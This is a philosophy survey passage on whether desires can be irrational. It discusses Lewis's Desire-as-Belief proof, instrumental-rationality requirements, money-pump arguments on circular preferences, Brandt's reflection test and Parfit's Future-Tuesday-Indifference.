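If a dog can want its dinner and a baby can want to be picked up, desiring cannot require more thought than dogs and babies are capable of. Shaw imagines a young child, Uma, who sees ice cream in a restaurant and wants some. Uma lacks the concept of a normative reason, yet her desire seems to make sense of her choosing the ice cream just as an adult's would.

Lauria and Deonna report two replies from Gregory. Perhaps animals have a minimal grasp of reasons, or perhaps they have drives rather than desires. The second reply is hard to believe of Uma, who can ask for the ice cream and be thrilled when it comes. The first is more promising, but Gregory's claim that desires are beliefs seems to become less informative as we lower the requirements for grasping a reason.

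Shaw thinks that the comparison with perception has the same problem if wanting something means that it appears to be supported by a reason, because Uma would then need the concept of a reason. That doesn't seem to follow, since a baby can presumably see that a ball is red before she has the concept of red. Oddie could say that ice cream seems good to Uma in a similar way, and Lauria can say that Uma represents eating it as what ought to be without having the concept of "ought". But Shaw complains that philosophers who place goodness in how something is represented, rather than in what is represented, rarely explain what this means. We know what it is to think that eating ice cream is good, but it is less clear what it is to represent eating it "as good" without thinking that.

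Shaw's own explanation appeals to biology. Human beings have desires such as hunger because these led our ancestors to do what they needed to survive and reproduce. When a shopper notices plump red strawberries and wants to eat them, her attention keeps returning to their colour, and she feels drawn to treat it as a point in favour of eating them, though she doesn't have to think that it is a reason. On this view, desires present things as good because their function is to guide us towards what is good for us, just as the function of perception is to represent things accurately.

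This account deals well with Uma, and with hunger and thirst generally. It offers less to a critic of Hume. Shaw assumes that people have reasons to eat, drink and do whatever else these desires evolved to promote, and Hume would ask where those reasons come from. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not those traits are good for the person who has them. And a man might want a dog to suffer even though nothing in his biology has malfunctioned.

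### Desire and the brain's reward system

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have a theory that does not require desires to represent anything as good. According to Tooming's summary of their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014), to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. The reward system is a set of structures in the brain that depend on the chemical dopamine and help animals to learn. On the standard account, which Lauria and Deonna outline, a monkey that wants a banana anticipates a certain reward, and its brain then compares this with what the monkey gets:

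prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If the banana is better than expected, the error is positive, and the monkey will try harder for bananas in future. If the banana is worse, the error is negative, and the monkey will try less hard. If the banana is as good as expected, the error is zero, and the monkey learns nothing.

This theory does well on all the cases that caused trouble for the others. Dogs and infants have reward systems, so they can desire. The radio man gets nothing from turning on radios, so his urge is probably not a desire. Tom's brain has learned from years of eating chocolate, so it is not surprising that one conversation with a scientist doesn't undo this. After a few painful mouthfuls, he might well stop wanting chocolate. The theory can also explain the facts about disappointment that Tooming relies on, and Tooming thinks that most of what he says about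 learning is compatible with it.

It does all this without making intrinsic desires true or false. The error in the monkey's case is in the prediction, as Hume would expect. Treating something as a reward is not the same as claiming that it deserves to be one. Lauria suggests that treating something as a reward may be how the brain represents it as what ought to be. That is possible, but the facts about dopamine don't require it, and he would need a further argument to show that a brain can be wrong about what to treat as a reward.

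The theory leaves out the fact that adults often think of what they want as good, and can lose interest in a career or a cause after deciding that it was never worth pursuing. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that these thoughts influence desires without being part of them. This is simpler than supposing that every desire contains a judgment of value, and it fits Tom and Uma better. It also means that an account of what desires are is not enough to show that the cruel man's desire is mistaken.

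Gregory, Oddie and Lauria can call the desire mistaken, but only if there are facts about reasons, value or what ought to be for it to misrepresent. Gregory describes the difficulty this creates in a 2026 review of Hazlett's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If nihilism were true and nothing was good, every desire would be inaccurate on Hazlett's view, and apparently irrational too. But even in a world without value, it is hard to believe that there would be anything wrong with a thirsty man wanting a glass of water.

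## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief about the good

The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) raised a difficulty for some of these views that would remain even if there were facts about what is good. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), he used probability theory to argue that the strength of a rational person's desire cannot always equal her confidence that what she wants would be good.

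Lewis began with a case that seems to count against Hume. Your philosophy department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that nobody said only "warm" desires can move us. This resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions. But an opponent may suggest that the cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good, and Lewis set out to refute a precise version of that suggestion.

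### Credence, learning and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose Nadia thinks her local library is as likely as not to start opening on Sundays. If A stands for "the library will start opening on Sundays", then her credence in A, written C(A), is 1/2.

A person's credence in B given A is her credence in B on the supposition that A is true. It equals her credence that both are true divided by her credence in A. If Nadia's credence that the library will open is 1/2, and her credence that it will open and be quiet is 3/8, then her credence that it will be quiet given that it opens is 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4.

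The usual rule for learning is conditionalising. When someone learns A and nothing more, her new credence in anything else should be her old credence in it given A. So if Nadia learns only that the library will open, her credence that it will be quiet should become 3/4.

The expected value of A, written V(A), is an average of the values of the ways A could come true, each weighted by the person's credence in it given A. If Nadia gives a quiet library a value of 0.8 and a noisy one 0.4, then V(A) = (3/4 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.4) = 0.7. Lewis took V(A) to measure how much a rational person desires A.

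### The proof

The thesis he tested was that a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good:

V(A) = C(A is good)

This has to remain true as she learns new things. For simplicity, Lewis put all values between 0 and 1 and treated A as either good or not good. His 1988 proof used a more complicated rule for learning, which allows for uncertain evidence, but he gave a simpler proof in *Desire as Belief II* (1996):

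1. Suppose that V(A) = C(A is good), both before and after a person learns something.
2. Learning A does not change V(A).
3. Learning A changes her credence that A is good to C(A is good, given A).
4. So C(A is good) must already equal C(A is good, given A). In other words, A must be irrelevant to whether A is good.
5. But learning something else can make A relevant to whether A is good.
6. So the thesis cannot hold for everyone who learns by conditionalising.

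Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, explains why step 2 holds. The weights in V(A) are already credences given A, so they stay the same when the person learns A. Nadia's weights remain 3/4 and 1/4 when she hears that the library will open. If she values a quiet library and a noisy one as much as before, V(A) is still 0.7.

To see why step 5 is true, suppose that Nadia is also unsure whether Sunday opening would be good, because it would help students but tire the staff. She begins with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations. Then a friend she trusts tells her that at least one of two things is true: the library will open on Sundays, or it would be good if it did. This rules out only the last combination.

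| | At first | After learning "A, or A is good" | After also learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A, and A is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Not A, and A is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not A, and A is not good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **C(A is good)** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

After hearing from her friend, Nadia has a credence of 2/3 that Sunday opening would be good. She then learns that the library will open, which lowers her credence to 1/2 but doesn't change V(A). If the thesis holds before she learns this, V(A) is 2/3 and remains 2/3, so the thesis fails afterward. If the thesis holds afterward, V(A) is 1/2 and was also 1/2 before, when her credence was 2/3, so the thesis failed then.

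Requiring only that desire and credence be roughly equal, or proportional, would not help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the two can differ greatly and that either can be the larger. For example, if Nadia had learned that A and "A is good" are not both true, her credence that A is good would have been 1/3, but her credence that A is good given A would have been 0.

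### Belief on a supposition

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, rejected the equation in step 1. On his version, desire matches the credence that A is good given A:

V(A) = C(A is good, given A)

Nadia's case is consistent with this equation, because her credence that A is good, conditional on A, stays at 1/2. The equation is also plausible in its own right. Suppose the council will open the library on Sundays only if a survey shows that people would benefit. Then the news that it will open is evidence that opening it is good, and Nadia should welcome that news more than her present credence in "A is good" would suggest.

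In his 1996 answer, Lewis argued that Huw Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G, given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, according to Campbell's reconstruction in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017). Rational people who started with the same credences and had the same evidence would then all want the same things. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". His target was a weaker view on which such people can still want different things.

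Lewis did not try to refute the stronger view, that rational people must all want what is objectively good, and this is a large concession. Clarke thought that the same fitness of things ought to guide every rational being, so he would have had no interest in the weaker view. If the stronger view is right, the man who wants his neighbour's dog to suffer may well be making a mistake, and Lewis's proof gives no reason to deny it.

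Campbell thinks Huw Price can avoid the stronger view by letting G differ from person to person. But if two people have the same beliefs and still measure value by different propositions, a Humean will say their desires differ.

Campbell also accuses Lewis of begging the question. He argues that if Lewis's thesis is true, the credence that A is good must always equal the credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. Lewis would then have been wrong to treat "A is good" as independent of A. But the example in the table counts against this equality. The friend's information raises Nadia's credence that A is good from 1/2 to 2/3, yet it cannot change any of her credences given A, because A already implies what the friend said. If the thesis requires this equality, which ordinary learning can break, we have a further reason to reject the thesis.

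### Wanting what an act would bring about

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could reject step 2 by adopting causal decision theory. Lewis's V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, whereas causal decision theory evaluates A by what it would bring about, and the two can differ.

In Newcomb's problem, a woman can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The news that she takes only the opaque box would be welcome, because it would mean she is probably rich. But taking both boxes gets her the small sum as well, whatever the opaque box contains. Lewis thought she should take both, though the other choice is more desirable. Robert Williams reports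 that Byrne and Hájek object to separating what is desirable from what is worth choosing.

On the causal theory, learning that A is true can change the value of A. While the woman thinks there may be a million dollars in the opaque box, she values taking both boxes highly. Once she learns that she will take both, she concludes that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, so she values taking both less.

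Robert Williams replies that the proof can usually be rebuilt. On one common version of causal decision theory, a person works out the value of an act under each hypothesis about what depends on what, and averages the results. Someone who is certain which hypothesis is true has nothing to average, so her causal values are the same as the values used in Lewis's proof, and the original proof applies to her.

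He finds one version that escapes the proof, but he thinks its advice is terrible. It relies on statements about what would happen if someone did something. On some theories of these statements, it is true that a fair coin tossed a billion times would not land heads every time. Now suppose the devil offers you two sweets to play a game in which you go to hell if every toss lands heads, and one sweet if you refuse. Under this version, the risk of hell has no weight, so you should play. The example depends on disputed theories of "would" statements, but it shows that escaping the proof this way has a drawback.

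### Letting "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit reject a different assumption, that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after a person learns something. On a simple subjectivist theory, when Nadia says that Sunday opening is good, she means that she approves of it. As her attitudes change, what she means by "good" may change too, in a way that keeps her desire for Sunday opening equal to her credence that it is good.

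Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. Whatever the value of V(A), we can nearly always find some proposition in which the person has exactly that credence, but that is no reason to say the proposition is about objective goodness. The subjectivist theory also seems to imply, like Hume's account of "vicious", that people who disagree are not contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people may assume their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

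Their version for "right" is more useful to a critic of Hume. Suppose the right act for someone is the one that would produce the most good according to her own credences. What is right for her then changes as she learns, even if what is good stays the same. She could still be mistaken about what is good, and her desires could be mistaken as a result. But on the simple subjectivist version, there is no standard of goodness apart from her own attitudes that her desires could fail to meet.

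### How good, and how sure

A person can be certain that something is good but want it only slightly, because it is only slightly good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, use this point to refute the view that desire is belief about the good, without relying on Lewis's proof. Suppose two of your friends fall overboard, and you are 90 per cent sure that saving one would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but you cannot be 180 per cent sure that doing so would be good.

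Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the credence that something is good with the amount of good a person expects from it. To calculate the good expected from A, we multiply each degree of goodness the world might have by the person's credence in that degree given A, and add up the results. This solves the problem of the two friends, since you can be equally sure that each rescue would be good and still expect twice as much good from saving both.

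Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this thesis. They disagree about what makes one world better than another. Humeans think this ultimately depends on people's desires. The thesis does not settle that disagreement, so it cannot show whether the man who wants the dog to suffer is mistaken.

Robert Williams objects that Broome's thesis relies on beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, though we might expect someone to be moved simply by believing that giving this money to charity is good. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* argues that the thesis can be true together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so defenders of the thesis have to give up at least one of those conditions.

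### Facts and values

Nadia's friend made an unusual statement, which mixed a fact about the library with a claim about what is good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, avoid the contradiction by separating facts from claims about value. They describe each possibility as a pair, a complete set of facts and a complete set of truths about value, and they consider people who treat facts as no evidence about value. If such people learn only facts, their credences about value never change, and the thesis Lewis attacks can survive. Bradley and List thus reject step 5 for the kinds of learning they allow.

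The restriction is severe. If Nadia learns that hundreds of students have nowhere to work on Sundays, she will reasonably become more confident that Sunday opening would be good. That claim is not purely about value, because its truth depends partly on how many students need the library. Bradley and List say that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, but few people have desires about anything so detailed.

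Where facts are evidence about value, Bradley and List would give up step 2 instead. Bradley and Stefánsson reject that step altogether. They follow Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Lewis was using, and measure a desire for A by the difference A would make. On this scale, the desire becomes neutral once the person is certain of A, much as Sam cannot simply want to see Niagara Falls while he is looking at it. For example, someone who is already sure that she will survive the day is not excited to hear that she will.

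This does not conflict with Robert Williams's calculation, which keeps the values of the complete possibilities fixed, whereas Jeffrey resets the scale so that whatever the person already knows counts as neutral. Lewis's simple thesis still fails on Jeffrey's scale. Once Nadia is certain that the library will open, her desire for it to open is neutral, though she may be more convinced than ever that opening it is good. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore defend Broome's thesis rather than the simple one, and they let the propositions about degrees of goodness shift with the scale. They add that the ranking of possibilities from better to worse can stay fixed and objective.

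### Views the proof does not reach

Graham Oddie seems to have exaggerated when he said that Lewis's 1988 result, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a subjectivist can take "A is good" to mean that A would satisfy the person's considered desires. If the proof works, it also refutes this version of the thesis, and nobody would conclude from that that people have no considered desires.

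Gregory holds that desires are beliefs about reasons, but he need not accept Lewis's equation. He can say that the strength of a desire depends on how strong the person believes the reason to be, not on how sure she is that there is one.

The proof also doesn't apply to the view that desires are appearances of value, because an appearance is not a credence. How bent a stick looks in water need not change when a person conditionalises on new evidence. However, Oddie also thinks an ideal person's desires would be in harmony with her beliefs about value. If harmony means that desire and credence are exactly equal, the proof applies to that ideal.

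Some philosophers think only that rationality requires certain desires to go with certain beliefs, and Michael Smith, a Humean about motivation, said that Humeans need not deny this. Lewis's proof still applies if the requirement is an exact equation, which is how Bradley and Stefánsson interpret Lewis's thesis. Replacing degrees of belief with plain belief does not always avoid the problem either, since John Collins proved a similar result for one such version in 1988. But the proof cannot refute the weaker requirement that anyone who is certain that A is good should want A to some degree, because a credence of 1 stays at 1 when a person conditionalises on anything she had thought possible. If Nadia is certain that Sunday opening would be good, she will still be certain of it when she learns that the library will open.

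## When a desire can be called irrational

Rationality may require anyone who is certain that something is good to want it a little. This would require only that her desires fit her beliefs, and would not tell her what is good. Several other standards also concern only how a person's attitudes fit together. More demanding standards test a desire against what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. On the most demanding view, some desires are irrational whatever else she believes or wants.

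### Wanting the means to an end

Philosophers who write about structural rationality have mostly discussed beliefs and intentions. In 2025 Alex Gregory applied the idea to desires, starting with means and ends. He argued that rationality requires that, if you desire an end and believe that something is a means to it, you desire the means. A woman who wants a beer and believes that the pub sells it, but has no desire to go there, violates this requirement.

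One objection concerns bad ends. If a man wants to harm himself and knows a means of doing so, it seems absurd that rationality should require him to want that means. Gregory answers that the requirement has "wide scope", meaning it applies to the whole combination of attitudes and not to the desire for the means alone. The man violates it if he has the end and the belief but lacks the desire for the means. He can comply by ceasing to want to harm himself, and he may have excellent reasons to do so.

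Another objection is that there are no separate instrumental desires for rationality to require. Michael Smith, Sinhababu, and Arpaly and Schroeder think that wanting to go to the pub is just wanting a beer and believing that the pub sells it, at least when the two are suitably connected. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, discusses the weaker thesis that the desire for the end and the belief about the means are at least part of the instrumental desire.

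Gregory replies that people can remember what they want without remembering why. A shopper keeps "eggs, milk, honey" in mind because it would be a nuisance to recall what each was for. He admits this example is not decisive, since wanting a cake and believing it needs eggs might simply dispose her to think of eggs in the shop. So he adds a case he thinks is harder to explain away.

A man who enjoys good coffee believes that CoffeeWorld sells it, so he wants to go there next week. A friend then tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes her, and if asked about the coffee, he would say it is awful. But he does not connect the news with his plans, and if asked whether he wanted to go there next week, he would still say yes. He seems to have kept the instrumental desire after losing the belief it depended on, which could not happen if the belief were part of the desire.

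Perhaps the man now wants to go to CoffeeWorld for its own sake, as someone who took up ballet to impress a girl may come to love ballet. But reminding him that the coffee is bad would probably end his desire, which it would not do if he wanted to go for its own sake. Or perhaps only his intention to go remains, since people tend to stick to their intentions until they reconsider them. Gregory answers this by changing the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country the man never intended to visit. He might still go on dreaming of a trip there after hearing that the coffee is bad.

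Gregory is badly placed to reject another reply, because in defending his theory that desires are beliefs about reasons, he said that people can keep a belief they have consciously rejected. Whenever the man thinks about next week, he may likewise still believe that CoffeeWorld's coffee is good. If so, the case does not show that his desire is a further state of mind, beyond the belief. It does count against Hume's remark that such discoveries make an action indifferent to us, because people often need to do some thinking before their desires change to fit what they have learned.

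### How much the requirement demands

As first stated, the requirement would require people to have too many desires. Someone who would like slightly shorter fingernails knows that a chainsaw would shorten them, but she is not irrational if she has no desire to use one. Gregory considered limiting the requirement to desires that might affect what a person intends to do. He rejected this because of the case of Sarah, who is about to be taken to the dentist against her will to have a healthy tooth pulled. Sarah wants to avoid needless pain but has no say in the matter. She would still seem irrational if she did not even want to be left alone. Gregory therefore applies the requirement only when a person has noticed that something is a means to what she wants.

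He also restricts it to ends that people want for their own sake. A man may want money only because he thinks it will make him happy. A well-paid job that he would hate would bring him money, but it would be strange if rationality required him to want the job, since it would defeat his purpose in wanting the money. Gregory uses the same restriction against an example of Broome's, in which a hungry man wants to be rid of his hunger and knows that dying would get rid of it. The man presumably wants food for its own sake, and dying would not get him food.

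The restriction does not help with wicked means to innocent ends. Suppose a man wants a larger house and notices that he could afford one by killing his father for his money. The requirement implies that he should want his father dead. Gregory accepts this, but says that the desire should be extraordinarily weak and that mentioning it sounds wrong only because doing so suggests that it matters. This is hard to believe. A son who notices the connection and has no wish for his father's death does not seem even slightly incoherent, and it would be odd to tell him that he could fix the problem by no longer wanting a larger house.

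Gregory briefly endorses four further requirements, which connect desires with beliefs about reasons and with intentions:

- If you believe you have a reason to do something, you desire to do it.
- If you believe you ought to do something, you desire to do it more than any alternative.
- If you most want to do something and believe you can, you intend to do it.
- If you most want to do something and believe you can, you do not intend anything that you believe would rule it out.

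He says these requirements need refining. For example, a person who most wants to see her sister at Christmas need not form the intention in March. The first two requirements apply to Anna. If she believes that her promise gives her a reason to water the tomatoes but does not want to water them at all, her attitudes conflict. She can resolve the conflict by coming to want to water them or, if she can do so honestly, by ceasing to believe that the promise gives her a reason.

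Despite Korsgaard's doubts, a Humean can accept the requirement about means and ends by treating it as a rule of coherence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report Stephen Darwall's view that such a rule implies nothing about what a person has reason to do. Michael Smith, in his part of Smith and Harcourt's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004), also treats instrumental rationality as coherence between what a person wants for its own sake and what she believes about means. He need not suppose that instrumental desires are separate states. Hume would probably have rejected even a rule of coherence, if Millgram is right that he thought no action or desire can conform to reason.

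The requirement to want what one believes one has reason to do can seem more threatening to Humeans, because it allows a belief to count against a person's intrinsic desires. Gregory suggests that we might strengthen it, so that a desire is permissible only if the person believes there is a reason for it. A man who wanted a dog to suffer while believing there was no reason to want this would then be irrational. But he could become coherent by deciding that the dog's suffering was worth wanting. As with means and ends, the fault lies in the combination, here of a desire and a belief, so a cruel man whose beliefs match his desires is not irrational in this way.

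### Preferences that go in a circle

A preference is a comparison between two things, and a person's preferences can fail to fit together even if each is harmless. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example involving coffee. Suppose Elena cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two lumps and three. She prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference, but she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

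If Elena really prefers one cup to another, there should be some small amount she would pay to swap. Suppose that she would pay £1 each time. She starts with one lump, and a waiter offers her three swaps in turn:

| | Elena's cup | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| At first | A (one lump) | £0 |
| After swapping A for C | C (three lumps) | £1 |
| After swapping C for B | B (two lumps) | £2 |
| After swapping B for A | A (one lump) | £3 |

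Elena has the cup she started with and £3 less, and the waiter can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many conclude that preferences like hers are irrational.

The obvious objection is that if Elena knows about all three offers, she can work backwards from the last. If she reaches the last offer, she will accept it and end up with one lump and £3 less. So when the waiter offers to swap her three lumps for two, she is choosing between keeping three lumps, having paid £1, and ending with one lump, having paid £3. She prefers the first, so she refuses and the trading stops. She has paid £1, but for a cup she prefers to the one she started with.

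*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different series of offers. Elena again has one lump, and the waiter tells her that he will make up to three offers and that accepting any of them ends the trading. The first offer is to pay £1 and keep her cup. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps in exchange for one. If she refuses that, he will offer her three lumps in exchange for one. Neither exchange carries a charge. She could refuse all three offers and keep her cup for free.

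Elena works backwards again. She would accept the last offer because she prefers three lumps to one. So at the second offer she would be choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between two lumps and having one lump and £1 less. Foresight protected her before, but if she prefers one lump to two by more than £1, it now leads her to pay £1 for what she already had.

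One could object that Elena has done nothing foolish, because she could not trust herself to refuse the later offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the argument criticizes the structure of her preferences, not her choice at the first offer. The only reason she can't trust herself is that her preferences go in a circle. The argument assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. Someone who believes in sticking to a plan would deny this.

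It is less clear that Elena's vulnerability is what makes her irrational. Most people never meet such a waiter. Gregory imagines someone whose preferences among three things are circular but who prefers a fourth thing to all of them, so the circle never affects her choices. She still seems irrational. The money pump may therefore be better as evidence that circular preferences are irrational than as an explanation of why they are.

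A Humean can accept this standard too. Any two of Elena's preferences are compatible, and the argument doesn't determine which of the three she should give up, so it counts only against the three together. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses similar arguments to defend three of the four axioms from which it derives expected utility theory, the view that a rational person ranks options by their expected value. For the fourth, continuity, it offers only something close to a money pump. But somebody could satisfy all four and still prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, as long as their other preferences were consistent with that one.

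Desires don't have to be consistent in the way beliefs do. Someone who believes both that the dentist is open and that it is closed must be wrong about one of them. But if she wants to go because of a toothache and also wants to stay away because of the drill, she need not be wrong about anything, since both desires respond to something real about the visit. She would be incoherent only if she intended both to go and not to go, or preferred each option to the other on balance. Desires for things wanted for their own sake can also reasonably conflict. A rescuer who can save only one of two strangers, for example, should presumably want to save each of them.

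In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett go further and defend some cases of ambivalence, by which they mean inconsistent desires that a person has not resolved. Verdejo notes that the demand for coherence among attitudes still seems, at first sight, to apply to desires. Both points can be right, because a person can want incompatible things without having circular preferences among them.

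### What would survive reflection

The American philosopher Richard Brandt (1910–1997) proposed a test for individual desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). On this test, a desire is rational if it would survive what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", and irrational otherwise. In this process, a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information at the times when it could make a difference. Brandt wanted the process to involve only facts and logic, with no appeal to anyone's opinion about what is worth wanting.

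Suppose a woman hates the idea of manual work because her parents always spoke of it with contempt. Her aversion might fade if she spent time with carpenters and often reminded herself where it came from. Williams corrected the desire to drink what is in the bottle because it depended on the false belief that the bottle held gin. By Brandt's test, an aversion can be irrational even if it no longer depends on any belief. The woman's aversion, for example, may have outlasted whatever she believed about carpenters as a child.

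But a desire may fade under reflection without having been a mistake. A man who repeatedly and vividly imagined what happens to food in his guests' stomachs might stop wanting to give dinner parties. The information would be true, though Brandt could say it is not relevant. But thinking about it does remove the desire, and it is hard to explain why it is irrelevant without saying that digestion is no reason to give up dinner parties, which is the kind of judgment Brandt meant to avoid.

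The English philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) objected that a man who knew the facts and was thinking clearly might still prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. Theories like Brandt's would then imply that he could rationally destroy the world. A defender could reply that nobody who wanted this would count as thinking clearly, but Parfit pointed out that this uses a judgment about the desire to define clear thinking. A defender could also reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would in fact have the desire. Parfit thought this hard to predict, and not a full answer even if true, because a theory of rationality should imply that the desire is irrational, if it is, and not merely depend on nobody having it.

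Humeans can accept Brandt's test, since it uses only information and its effects on what people want. It can be used to criticise a single desire by predicting how a person would change. Hume would agree that reflection can change our passions, but he would ask why the later passion should be more reasonable than the earlier one.

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that a person has a normative reason to do what she would want herself to do, in her actual situation, if she were fully rational. A fully rational person, on his account, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith took these conditions from Williams, but he thought that correct deliberation also includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified. A woman who wants to help her brother, a colleague and a stranger might come to want to help people in need generally.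 This new desire would explain the others, much as a general theory explains separate observations. She might also lose a desire that fitted badly with the rest.

Smith also thought that all fully rational people would want the same things to happen in any given situation. Otherwise, he said, there would be no normative reasons of the kind we talk about, since when we argue about reasons we assume that the same answer applies to everyone. He pointed to moral disputes, such as the one about slavery, in which argument eventually produced wide agreement.

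Fully rational people probably would not all agree, because each person has to start from the desires they already have when unifying them. A cruel man could unify his by coming to want all animals to suffer, not just his neighbour's dog. His desires would then be more coherent, but worse. Smith could reply that the man would change if he imagined the animals' pain vividly enough. Some cruel people would, but others enjoy cruelty because they imagine the pain so well. Hume could say that arguments about slavery only extended a sympathy people already had.

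Gregory notes that whether morality can be derived from coherence depends partly on how much coherence requires. Smith needs it to require more than wanting the means to one's ends and having no circular preferences. He needs requirements that would lead everyone to the same desires, whatever desires they started with. If such requirements exist, a Humean can still hold, as Smith did, that action requires a desire, but has to give up the claim that reason favours no intrinsic desire over another. The cruel man's desire would then be irrational because no fully rational person would have it. If no such requirements exist, Smith's standard can criticise the cruel man's desire only for fitting badly with his other desires.

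### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit thought that some desires are irrational in themselves, using "irrational" broadly to mean open to rational criticism. He proposed that it is irrational to want something that is in no way worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. In his view, Hume reached the opposite conclusion because he took reasoning to be only about beliefs, whereas there are also reasons for acting. On this view, a desire can be irrational because it gives its owner no reason to act. Donald Hubin similarly asks whether basic desires can be "rationally impotent".

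Parfit did not think that odd tastes are irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many people cannot bear the squeak of chalk but do not mind very similar sounds. He also cited with approval Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea. Parfit thought it more plausible to call desires irrational when people choose between different pains and pleasures.

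A man cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he himself will be the one in pain. He knows that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit called his attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference, and argued as follows:

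1. The man prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday.
2. The fact that an agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. So his preference is irrational, although it does not depend on any false belief.

Parfit compared this man with one who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. The second man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as one and a half. Many people care less about pain that is further off, and Parfit left open here whether that is irrational. But he found it hard to believe that pain could matter half as much just because it comes in the fifty-third week instead of the fifty-second.

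A Humean will object to step 3. According to Hutcheson, nobody has a further reason for wanting what he wants for its own sake. If preferences without further reasons were irrational, it would also be irrational to prefer less pain to more. Parfit has to say that there is a reason for the preference for less pain, because pain is worth avoiding whether or not the person already cares about it. Humeans deny this claim, and the example illustrates it without proving it.

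A Humean also can't easily condemn the man for incoherence. His preferences on Monday need not be circular, and he chooses suitable means to what he wants. He might pay on Monday to have the operation on Tuesday and then, just after midnight, pay much more to postpone it. But his preferences, unlike Elena's, change between the two payments.

The American philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which criticises her, she distinguished two ways to fill in the story. In one, his attitude changes at midnight, so on Monday he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. We may then be condemning something like an injustice done by one person to another rather than an irrational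 desire.

Alternatively, the man might remain indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls such a character Indy and supposes that he goes through a regular cycle, with periods of detachment from pain that happen to fall on Tuesdays. He then feels as a monk might while walking on hot coals. Because the pain does not distress him then, he does not mind the prospect of it either. Indy is very unusual, but once we picture him in detail, he no longer seems clearly irrational.

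*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He may only be choosing to have his pains when they will not make him suffer, as most people would if they could.

The reply proposes a choice that would separate the two motives. One option is intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes Indy think it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment does not help him. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did.

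This is a good objection to relying on Indy. Parfit's own description also counts against using him, since the man Parfit described cares in the normal way on Tuesdays. Street's remarks about a man at war with himself are therefore closer to Parfit's case. They suggest that some of our disapproval is on behalf of the man who will be lying on the operating table, though probably not all of it is. We can still ask why on Monday he should care about his pain on every day but one, and he has no answer.

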